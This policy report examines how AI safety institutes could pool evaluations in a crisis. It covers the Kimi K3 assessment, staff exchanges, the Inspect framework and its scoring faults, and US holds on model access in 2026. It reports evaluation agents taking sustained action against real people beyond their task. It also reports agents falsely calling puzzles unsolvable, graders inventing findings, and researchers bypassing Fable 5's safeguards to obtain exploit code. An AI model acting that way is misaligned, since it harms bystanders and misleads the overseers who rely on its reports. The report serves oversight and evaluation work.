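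In 2026 the UK and US institutes sometimes tested the same models separately. US CAISI evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, that spring and summer. In July, UK AISI published its own study of both models' hacking abilities. A second evaluation is useful, as the 2024 results showed, but in a crisis the institutes might prefer to take one model each.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the download date. The timing was useful because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

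The institutes kept the test small, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They used one benchmark of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and one simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the most capable models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack, where it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

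The institutes found that the model was well behind the best American ones but could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network on its own, which would have been useful for a minister to know. They called the results preliminary and gave a wide margin of error for the model's overall ability, because they had estimated it from one benchmark. They did not say which institute had run which test, so outsiders cannot tell whether they split the work or both did all of it.

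A week is far quicker than the seven weeks the network's pilot may have taken, but Kimi K3 was already on the market, so the institutes did not need to negotiate access to an unreleased model. The Kimi K3 test is the only joint evaluation with UK AISI since 2024 in NIST's list of US CAISI's publications up to December 2026. The two institutes have not published a joint test of an unreleased model since o1.

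The partnership has survived some strain. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, still named the institute's American counterpart as a partner.

### What it takes to lend a specialist

Suppose US CAISI wanted a British cyber specialist in Washington for the hospital case described earlier. The specialist would need a security clearance, and the American government would have to accept the British clearance or make its own checks. That should be easier for these two countries than for most, as the 2025 deal calls them each other's "most trusted security and defense partners". CAISI also describes its national security evaluations as unclassified, so a visitor might be able to do part of the work without a clearance.

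The developer's consent could be harder to obtain. Companies deal with each institute separately. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, for example, announced agreements with both in 2026. An access agreement could avoid this problem by naming partner staff in advance.

Employment rules would probably prevent US CAISI from hiring the visitor. According to its careers page of 30 September 2026, CAISI requires employees to be US citizens and, with some exceptions, to work in person. No team was hiring then. A seconded specialist would normally stay on the British payroll, which might avoid the citizenship rule. In December 2025 CAISI listed "guest researcher arrangements" as an alternative to federal hiring. This looks like the most plausible route, although it is unclear whether a foreign government's employee could use it. The visitor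 would also need a visa that allowed the work. Because UK AISI already pays less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it would probably have to cover the extra cost of living in Washington to find volunteers.

An accident at UK AISI in 2026 showed why liability matters. During a cyber evaluation, the institute's agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. If an American specialist on loan to the institute had set up that test, the two governments would have had to decide who should compensate the victims and who could discipline the specialist. They would find these questions much easier to settle before an accident.

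The same accident kept the British institute's own staff busy. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, assigned several teams to security work and got help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute reported the accident in August and could not resume most evaluations until around the start of October. During those weeks it would have had few cyber specialists to lend.

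The two governments could settle most of this in advance for a short list of named people by checking clearances, obtaining visas, agreeing who pays and who is liable, and asking developers to admit those people. But they could not guarantee that a particular specialist would be free that week, that a developer with no agreement would open its model to a foreign visitor, or that no political objection would arise at the last minute. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Both companies had worked with the institute for years.

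### Canada, Australia and weaker wording

Britain has also discussed exchanges with Canada and Australia, again without publishing a record that anyone has gone.

| Agreement | On staff | On testing |
|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | "explore personnel exchanges" | At least one joint test of a public model |
| UK–Canada partnership, May 2024 | Measures to "facilitate professional exchanges and secondments" | Shared expertise and computing |
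| UK–US technology deal, September 2025 | "exchanging talent between the Institutes" | Best practice in measurement |
| UK–Australia memorandum, May 2026 | "open the door to staff exchanges" (British account only) | Joint research on testing methods |
| UK–Canada renewal, October 2026 | "exploring staff exchanges" | Exploring "coordinated evaluations" |
| Australia–Canada memorandum | Nothing listed | Exchange of information on evaluations |

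The UK and Canada have weakened their commitment to staff exchanges. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two countries planned in May 2024 to put measures in place for secondments. Britain also promised the Canadian institute a share of its priority time on a national computing resource for their joint research. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), dated 13 October, commits them only to "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations". It mentions neither shared computing nor any secondment under the first deal. More than two years on, the governments are again only considering exchanges, which suggests that the practical obstacles were greater than they expected or that nobody made exchanges a priority. The renewal is more specific about sharing information, and provides for sensitive reports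 to go through Five Eyes channels.

The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions staff exchanges, but the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) does not list them among the agreement's aims. Australia was still setting up its institute, so visiting staff would have been useful to it, but it would have had fewer of its own to send. Australia's memorandum with Canada covers information, joint research and guidelines, and the Australian Government does not list staff exchanges there either.

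### Whether to post people permanently

A standing secondment would keep one or two specialists at the partner institute at all times, replaced every year or so. Their visas, clearances and pay would be in place before an emergency began, and already knowing the host's software and colleagues could save days. In the network's pilot, three teams had to exchange code and logs to find out why their scores differed, and a colleague who had worked in both places might have spotted the cause much sooner.

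The main objection is that every institute would need the same few people at once. A dangerous flaw in a widely used model would affect Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia on the same day, and moving a specialist from London to Washington would not increase the total number of specialists. Britain is the obvious country to lend staff, since UK AISI is larger and better funded than its American counterpart, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But Britain has raised the possibility of exchanges with three countries, and others want its help too. After UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries were "extremely interested in working with us", as quoted in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

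The objection is convincing for a crisis that hits every institute, but some crises hit one institute much harder than the others. UK AISI's accident took up several of its teams, and an American who already knew its systems could have helped them. Swapping staff would also be less of a loss than lending them, because each institute would gain a specialist for the one it sent away.

A standing staff exchange between the UK and US institutes seems worthwhile, mainly to help them understand each other's work. One or two visitors would add little extra capacity in a crisis. Dividing the tests between the institutes looks more promising for that purpose, since each team could keep its own specialists. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week, apparently without anyone moving to the other institute. A visitor could help arrange such a division if their own institute did not call them home as soon as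 the crisis began. The governments would need to agree on that before the posting started.

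## Inspect and other shared test software

Two institutes can divide a test without moving staff if both can run the same code. The most likely candidate is Inspect, the free framework that UK AISI released in May 2024. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* quotes Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, as hoping it could be "a building block for AI safety institutes". UK AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded.

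### From question to score

A test in Inspect has three basic parts. The dataset holds the questions and usually the right answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by sending it the question once or by letting it work through many steps with tools. The scorer compares that answer with the right one. If the model has to run programs, the test also needs a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from everything else. Inspect records the whole run in a log.

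The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* includes a small test of how well a model gives cyber security advice. One question asks how to store passwords securely for a login system. The target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, which scrambles each password irreversibly after mixing in random data. To define the test, a researcher writes a short Python file that names the dataset, tells the model to answer briefly as a security expert, and chooses a scorer. The researcher then starts the run by typing a single command that names the file and a model.

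Inspect sends each question to the model and collects the replies. Since a correct reply could take many forms, a second model grades whether it matches the target. If the researcher doesn't choose a second model, the model under test grades its own replies, which a partner institute would want to know. Inspect then averages the grades. If the grader accepted 12 of 16 replies, the score would be 75%. The standard error, roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), would be 11 percentage points, so this test could not reliably separate two models whose true scores were ten points apart.

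Other tests use simpler scorers that look for the answer in the model's text and compare it with the target. Either step can fail. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. A colleague who opens the log can see the model's full reply next to its score and spot the mistake.

The colleague can also apply a new scorer to the old log without running the model again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that a team can run a test with scoring switched off and score it later. This separation helps with pooling because generating the answers usually takes most of the time and money.

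A hacking test has the same parts but a more elaborate solver. In the documentation's example, an agent with a command line and Python searches a sealed Linux machine for a hidden string of text. It can submit up to three answers and exchange at most 30 messages, and the scorer checks whether the string appears in its answer. Inspect runs outside this sandbox and sends in each command the model requests. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three ways of building the sandbox, from a few lightweight containers on one computer to full virtual machines for the riskiest tests. Users must also decide which tools the agent gets, how hard the sandbox should be to escape, and whether the agent can reach the internet.

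### Who uses Inspect

The best-documented users of Inspect are independent evaluators. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months and now builds all its new evaluations on it. METR, which tests how much models can do on their own, has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it.

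Government users are harder to identify. UK AISI helped US CAISI adopt the sandboxing tools, and it mentions other government institutions without naming them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also refer to several national institutes, including in the United States. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to reading test logs by staff from UK AISI, US CAISI, METR and other organisations, uses a companion program called Inspect Scout for its examples. The British and American institutes could therefore probably exchange Inspect tests already, but it is less clear which of the other eight members could.

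Some AI companies also know the software. UK AISI lists Inspect extensions from Anthropic, for testing how models behave, and from Hugging Face, for running tests on its own chips. The listing doesn't show that either company uses Inspect to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Not every institute has settled on Inspect. The Japan AI Safety Institute released its own free tool, the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, in September 2025. It built the tool to put its guides on evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) into practice, and has worked with several companies since October 2025 to improve it (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). It is unclear whether the tool can exchange tests or logs with Inspect. Korea and Singapore each built their own test system for their 2026 comparison.

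### Ready-made tests and the Engineering Playbook

UK AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, in 2024. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, described "dozens" of evaluations in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cyber security. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) counted more than 70, and the collection now has over 200. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* suggests using the collection to check whether unusual results in a testing exercise make sense. A crisis team could do this by running a familiar test alongside a new one. If the familiar test also gave a strange score, the team would suspect its own set-up before the model.

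Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection. Its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* says that the nonprofit accepts code only from people it has already approved, but that others can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. An institute with an urgent correction could change its own copy at once, but everyone else might have to wait for it. Getting a few staff at each institute approved now would be an easy precaution.

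UK AISI has also released Inspect Cyber, a package for building hacking tests. According to *Inspect Cyber*, teams had often rewritten large amounts of set-up code for each new benchmark, which slowed research and made it harder to collaborate. An institute facing an unfamiliar agent during a crisis would have even less time to rewrite set-up code.

The Engineering Playbook of June 2026 covers the infrastructure around the tests in five layers. "Evaluate" is Inspect itself, and "Isolate" covers the sandboxes. "Connect" covers linking researchers to the companies whose models they test in a way that lets an institute control costs and audit what its staff do. "Run" describes a researcher's computer, data and working environment, and "Scale" explains how to host the largest downloadable models on a supercomputer. UK AISI links to the code that it has published. It presented the Playbook to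 the other members at their 2026 meeting in Seoul.

The Playbook should help newer institutes, such as Australia's, avoid designing everything from scratch. But it is only a set of instructions, so each institute must still build and pay for its own platform. It would be little help to an institute that first opened it during an emergency.

### Passing a test between three institutes

In the hypothetical hospital case, specialists in London could spend a day writing a test that puts an agent inside a copy of a hospital network and scores whether it steals passwords. When they finished, around midday in Washington, the American team could run the same test on rival models by changing the model name in the command. Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers, and its maintainers often add new models, including Gemini 4 Argon on 14 October 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 25 October. By evening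 in Washington, staff in Australia would be starting work and could check the logs.

No institute has publicly reported doing this in a day. But Dubois and colleagues show why the third team's work would matter. In their worked example, models attempted the 40 Cybench hacking puzzles ten times each and scored lower than expected. When the researchers read some transcripts, they found agents declining important steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway, so the low scores partly reflected refusals and did not show what the models could do. An official who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were poor hackers, when a criminal who got past the refusals could have found them quite capable.

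The researchers first searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed many refusals because the models phrased them in different ways. They then had another model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to try. To check the labels, a researcher labelled a validation set by hand. The automated labels were right 99% of the time on 400 samples. The check also revealed agents that had abandoned a puzzle by claiming it was unsolvable, so the researchers rewrote one category to include them.

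That much checking would be hard to fit into a day, since 400 transcripts at five minutes each would take one person 33 hours. Dubois and colleagues suggest ways to choose which to read, such as looking for runs that nearly hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and hard puzzles solved by a model that failed easy ones. They also warn that automated readers sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, or report something that isn't in the transcript. Asking the automated reader to cite the relevant lines makes false reports easier to catch.

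### What the institutes would still have to find

Inspect can only test a model that the user can already access. For a commercial model, the user normally needs an account and an API key from the provider. Sharing the software does not give a partner institute early access to an unreleased model.

Agents can use a lot of computing power, and testing on a small budget can make a dangerous model look safe. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Two institutes could run identical code and still disagree about a model because one had the budget for longer attempts.

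Governments have shown little interest in pooling their computers. Britain plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030, in addition to its existing Isambard-AI machine. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* argues for such spending, warning that when a country rents its AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". That reasoning does not rule out lending spare computing time to an ally, but Britain's 2024 promise of computing time to Canada is missing from the 2026 renewal. A small reserve of computing time for emergencies would be more useful than a general promise to share.

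The public test collections leave out the most dangerous material. Canada's institute has argued for openness about methods while withholding sensitive biological, chemical and cyber datasets, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A partner institute may therefore have the software to run a test but lack the test questions.

A sandbox's safety depends on the machine and network around it, and on staff configuring it correctly. UK AISI wrote the sandboxing toolkit, yet its own agents acted against real people during a test in July 2026. Downloading the toolkit would not make up for an institute's lack of a secure site.

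Institutes that share test software still need people who can interpret the results. France's institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators with few resources first establish which decision their work will inform and what results would change it. This is good advice for an emergency, because a minister deciding whether to disconnect a hospital needs to know whether an AI agent can get through its defences, and may not care whether the agent succeeds in 40% or 50% of attempts. Software can calculate those percentages, but an experienced person has to judge whether the test resembles the real hospital.

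### The same mistake in every country

With common software, every institute could make the same mistake and take the matching results as confirmation. In the network's pilot, the teams found a fault in how software extracted answers because Singapore's score differed from the other two. If all three had used the same faulty code, their scores would have matched but been wrong.

Suppose three institutes each write their own program, and each program has a 5% chance of containing a serious scoring fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three programs are faulty is 0.05³, or about 0.01%, compared with 5% if the institutes share one program. Real programs are not fully independent, since programmers tend to make similar mistakes, but three matching results from one program are still much weaker evidence than they look.

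Such faults do occur in Inspect. The maintainers corrected all of the following within six weeks, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*:

| Date of correction (2026) | Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Correct multiple-choice answers in bold, in brackets or in mathematical notation counted as wrong | Scores too low |
| 25 September | The F1 scorer miscounted repeated words | Scores too high or too low |
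| 29 September | The wrong model could do the grading when one test covered several models | Unpredictable |
| 6 October | Two scorers gave full marks when the target answer became blank during processing | Scores too high |
| 28 October | An agent's commands could bypass the recording of the transcript | Incomplete logs |

The F1 fault affected the same kind of measure the institutes had used in their pilot. Suppose the right answer is "ten to ten" and the model replies "ten". A scorer that counts each distinct word once matches half of the right answer and gives an F1 of 0.67, while one that counts every word matches a third of it and gives 0.5. The multiple-choice fault could have changed the ranking of models, because a model that often put its answers in bold would have lost marks that a model answering in plain text kept.

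Shared logs also carry a security risk. UK AISI warns users of *inspect score* to rescore only logs they trust, because rescoring runs code that the log names. The maintainers tightened the rules for rescoring in late October, but an institute receiving a partner's log during a cyberattack would still be wise to open it on an isolated machine.

A copied platform could spread weaknesses too. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for flaws in a test copy of the research platform that the Playbook covers. AI models found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data, and one model found it for less than £150. A basic commercial alarm system detected none of the automated agent's activity. UK AISI fixed the flaws. It is unclear whether another institute following the Playbook would have reproduced them.

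Defenders of common software reply that anyone can inspect open code. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and the maintainers published 24 versions between 16 September and 31 October, roughly one every two days. Users could read about each fault as soon as a correction came out, whereas a fault in an institute's private code might stay hidden for years. This is a good argument for open code, although faults still got into released versions. Frequent updates also mean that two institutes could score the same transcripts differently because one had updated its software that week, so they should agree on a version before they start.

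The other reply is that institutes can share a framework without sharing every method. One institute can write its own prompts, choose a different grading model or apply its own scorer to a partner's log. Such a scorer would probably have caught the first four faults in the table and cost much less than a new run. The institute would not need to use Inspect for this, since Transluce offers software that imports Inspect's logs into its own analysis tool. But no new scorer can recover a command missing from the log. To catch that kind of fault, somebody would have to run part of the test on a different system.

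In an emergency, the time saved by sharing test software is probably worth the risk that every institute repeats the same mistake. Institutes with incompatible software might spend the first day getting a partner's test to work. But ministers should treat matching scores from the same version of Inspect as little more than one result. Before ministers act on a score, one institute should read a sample of the transcripts, and another should repeat a small part of the test with different software. Japan, Korea and Singapore may be well placed to repeat the test because they have built systems of their own.

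## Models withheld from allied institutes in 2026

Shared test software only helps an institute that has access to the model. In 2026 the US government twice cut off that access for allies. In June an export order barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days. Later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. That request became public on 24 September, and on 11 October a newspaper reported that the White House had dropped it. Britain is America's closest partner in the network, so the other members had little reason to expect better treatment.

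| Date in 2026 | Event | UK AISI's position |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview for selected organisations | Tests it and publishes results |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Has already tested Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | US export order bars foreign nationals from both models | Loses access, as all users do |
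| 30 June | US lifts the order | Is using Mythos 5 in tests by July |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Has no access before release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | Tests it that week |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Reportedly has no access before release |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request | Still lacks Mythos 5.1 |
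| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | May receive unreleased models again |

### Mythos Preview and who could use it

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own systems. This programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

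UK AISI had access to the model and published the first independent assessment. It is unclear which other foreign governments could use it, since the Glasswing figure does not separate companies from public bodies. Ministers elsewhere were worried about the model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes crisis meetings of finance ministers and central bankers. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the model "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

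Australia's response shows how one institute's access can help another country. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, ASD (2026) updated its advice to Australian organisations, relying heavily on the British results. UK AISI had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to link single hacking tasks into a complete intrusion, though it was not dramatically better than older models at the individual tasks. In some runs it finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. But the simulated network had no active defenders or alarms, and the model often got stuck where a network's designers had separated office computers from industrial machinery. ASD advised organisations to build layered defences that stop an intruder from moving around. It did not mention any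 Australian test of the model.

### The June export order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for public use and Mythos has fewer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), UK AISI, the US government and private testers spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

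Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order's covering letter gave no details, and Anthropic said it at first received only verbal evidence. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. It reported that many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight it tested could produce the exploit.

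Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, so a second opinion was valuable. According to Anthropic, US CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. UK AISI was well placed to give another opinion because its staff had just spent weeks attacking the same safeguards, but the order excluded them. Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments. This was a small emergency of the kind that pooling is meant to help with, but US export law stopped another member of the network from contributing.

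The order would also have applied to staff on loan from other institutes. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement in which the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls and referred to "deemed export". Under this rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. A British specialist on secondment to US CAISI would therefore have lost access at the same time as colleagues in London, unless the government had issued a licence.

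On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign partners. UK AISI had Mythos 5 by July at the latest. AISI (2026) identified it as the model behind the most serious part of its testing accident that month.

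### Washington's say over who gets access

The companies regained only some control when the export order ended. On 17 July CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed government approval for its list of Glasswing partners, and that OpenAI needed the same for a similar programme called Daybreak. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

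Anthropic promised American agencies expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with significant computing power to test them and technical staff to work beside the agencies' evaluators. It made these promises on 30 June, the day the government lifted the export controls. The promises did not prevent Anthropic from also giving UK AISI early access, but it announced no similar package for a foreign institute.

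### When the hold on British testing began

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that Anthropic had never left the British institute out of its pre-release tests before.

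UK AISI could still have used Fable 5.1, which anyone could buy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cyber security. A tester can use Fable to learn how well those safeguards work, but needs the less restricted version to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic did let at least one outside group, the American nonprofit METR, test the model before release.

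Politico first reported on Thursday 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the day after Politico's report. Kelly connected the request to the models the two companies had launched on 22 September.

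The exact start of the hold is unclear. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, dates the White House's instruction to September and says it led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI must have missed its turn to test the model in August, before the release. If the White House was the cause, it had probably spoken to Anthropic by then.

OpenAI's Astra complicates this account because the hold did not affect OpenAI and Anthropic equally. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and rated its cyber security capability "critical", yet Jones reports that UK AISI tested it that same week. American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra in time, or the White House may have approached Anthropic before OpenAI.

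The hold therefore lasted at least the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days, from the model's release to the reported reversal, plus whatever testing time UK AISI would normally have had in August.

The practical loss was probably smaller than those figures suggest. UK AISI's pause after the July accident would have prevented it from running its most demanding hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 for much of the hold anyway. It could still have done other work, as the Astra test shows, and it would have lost more if the hold had been longer.

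### The reasons each side gave

The White House wanted to secure American systems before other countries received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the United States went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

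The first argument, about security, has some force. A model that finds software flaws quickly will find them in hospitals, banks and government departments, which need time to fix them. The second argument, about ownership, would apply equally to a model with no dangerous abilities. The official's claim about past policy is hard to check. UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, so if the policy already existed, it cannot always have delayed Britain's access until after release. It may only have given American agencies access first.

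British officials said little in public. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued "to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Narayan, the AI minister, was lobbying Washington privately. Their public restraint is understandable, because Britain could not force either company to share a model, and a public quarrel might have put the rest of its access at risk.

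Anthropic had to deal with both governments. On 9 September, the day Jones and Kelly published their articles about Mythos 5.1, Teresa Carlson, the company's head of public-sector business, told a conference that Anthropic wanted the Five Eyes countries to be able to use all its tools, according to FedScoop. That would still leave out six of the network's ten members.

### Access since October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the Trump administration. Butcher lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again. If that is right, Washington had also held up British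 testing of models from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

The reversal permits the companies to share but does not oblige them to. Neither Butcher nor The Straits Times describes any written terms, such as a limit on how long an American review may take or a promise that the White House will not repeat its request. It is also unclear whether American agencies still review models first. UK AISI's access therefore seems to work much as it did before September, through voluntary arrangements with each developer, though the White House has now shown that it can interrupt them.

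Allied institutes might be able to use another route to models that are already on the market. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply for access to the advanced cyber capabilities of Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and some other models through a verification programme. But an institute that gets access this way after release has lost the weeks in which it could have warned the developer or its own government.

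### Different national priorities

The members' governments want different things from early access. American officials worry most about rivals. When the June controls ended, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Washington had increased its oversight of new models partly because it feared misuse by Chinese and Russian military intelligence services. An official with that worry will see every additional foreign user, even a friendly one, as a possible source of leaks.

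Britain sees early testing as the basis for its defences and wants common rules. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has pledged to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue international safety standards. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, but the American position may be changing. Two days before the reported reversal, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

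Australia's Department of Home Affairs took a third view in May, telling government bodies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. It wanted them to fix neglected basics first, such as installing security updates promptly.

These priorities could conflict badly in a crisis, though they are compatible in quiet times, when Britain tests models, Australia reads the results and American officials worry about leaks. In the hypothetical hospital case, American officials might want to examine the agent's underlying model alone until American hospitals were safe, while the same agent was stealing passwords from British and Australian hospitals. The review-first policy would make the allies wait for the model when they most needed it.

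### Why institutes keep things from one another

Classification can prevent an institute from helping a partner, even when it wants to. Governments classify information when they believe disclosing it would harm national security, and only people with the right clearance and a need to know may then read it. An unclassified test can produce a result that officials decide to classify, such as a working attack on a power grid. The institute that ran the test may then be unable to tell a partner even which model to worry about.

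Originator control can also delay sharing. Suppose Amazon had given its June report to the US government on the condition that officials ask before passing it on. US CAISI would have needed Amazon's consent to show the report to UK AISI, which would have needed permission again to show it to the Canadian institute. Each request might take only an hour during office hours, but the people who can answer it may be asleep or busy with the same emergency.

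Agreements with developers can be just as restrictive. Much like Adan and colleagues, Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares too much. UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill, so it has its own reasons to withhold things from the rest of the network.

Thurnherr's last concern is leaks, which become more likely with more recipients. A criminal could copy the techniques that testers use to draw harmful help from a model, or learn from the results that a line of work is more promising than it had seemed. Even safety research carries some risk, because making a model more reliable also makes it more useful to people with bad intentions.

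### What the UK and US institutes should share

Thurnherr suggests asking whether information that might be useful to the network includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked. If both answers are no, the British and American institutes should share it with the whole network. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

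| Thurnherr's tier | What it contains | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; test software such as Inspect; definitions of an AI incident | Builds other institutes' capacity at little risk |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Early research; forecasts of capabilities and risks; detailed test methods; results of pre-deployment tests once the model is out; results of later tests | Useful to partners, but a leak could help attackers or annoy developers |
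| "High trust": do not share with the network by default | Access to unreleased models; test results before release; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; model weights and other trade secrets | A leak could help competitors or hostile states and cost an institute the developer's trust |

The tiers describe the network's behaviour fairly well. Its members share software and guidance freely, and UK AISI's published results on Mythos Preview belong in the middle tier. But most of what an institute would need in a crisis is in the top tier. In the hospital case, a partner would want the developer's incident report and perhaps access to an unreleased fix. Thurnherr's two questions concern the harm that sharing could do, and the benefits she lists, such as trust and agreement on standards, are long-term. In an emergency, institutes would also need to ask how much harm a partner would suffer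 by the next morning without the information.

The proposal also groups Britain with the United States. Thurnherr reasoned that both had frontier AI companies at home and so had privileged access that the other members lacked. She warned that either institute might lose that advantage, and in 2026 Britain lost it for a time and became one of the allies waiting for information. If high-trust material is shared only between trusted allies, Britain's access depends largely on whether the United States still considers it one when a new model arrives.

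In 2026, the Canadian institute argued for sharing test methods openly while keeping back sensitive datasets. This goes further than Thurnherr, who would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods. The difference may be small in practice, since an institute could describe how it built a simulated company network and scored the attacks without handing over the attack code.

ASD's April advice is good evidence that selective disclosure can work. The agency based much of its guidance on a published description of UK AISI's test, and apparently needed neither the model nor the test files. But selective disclosure only works if a member of the network has tested the model and is free to discuss it. During the hold on Mythos 5.1, the United States was the only member likely to meet both conditions.

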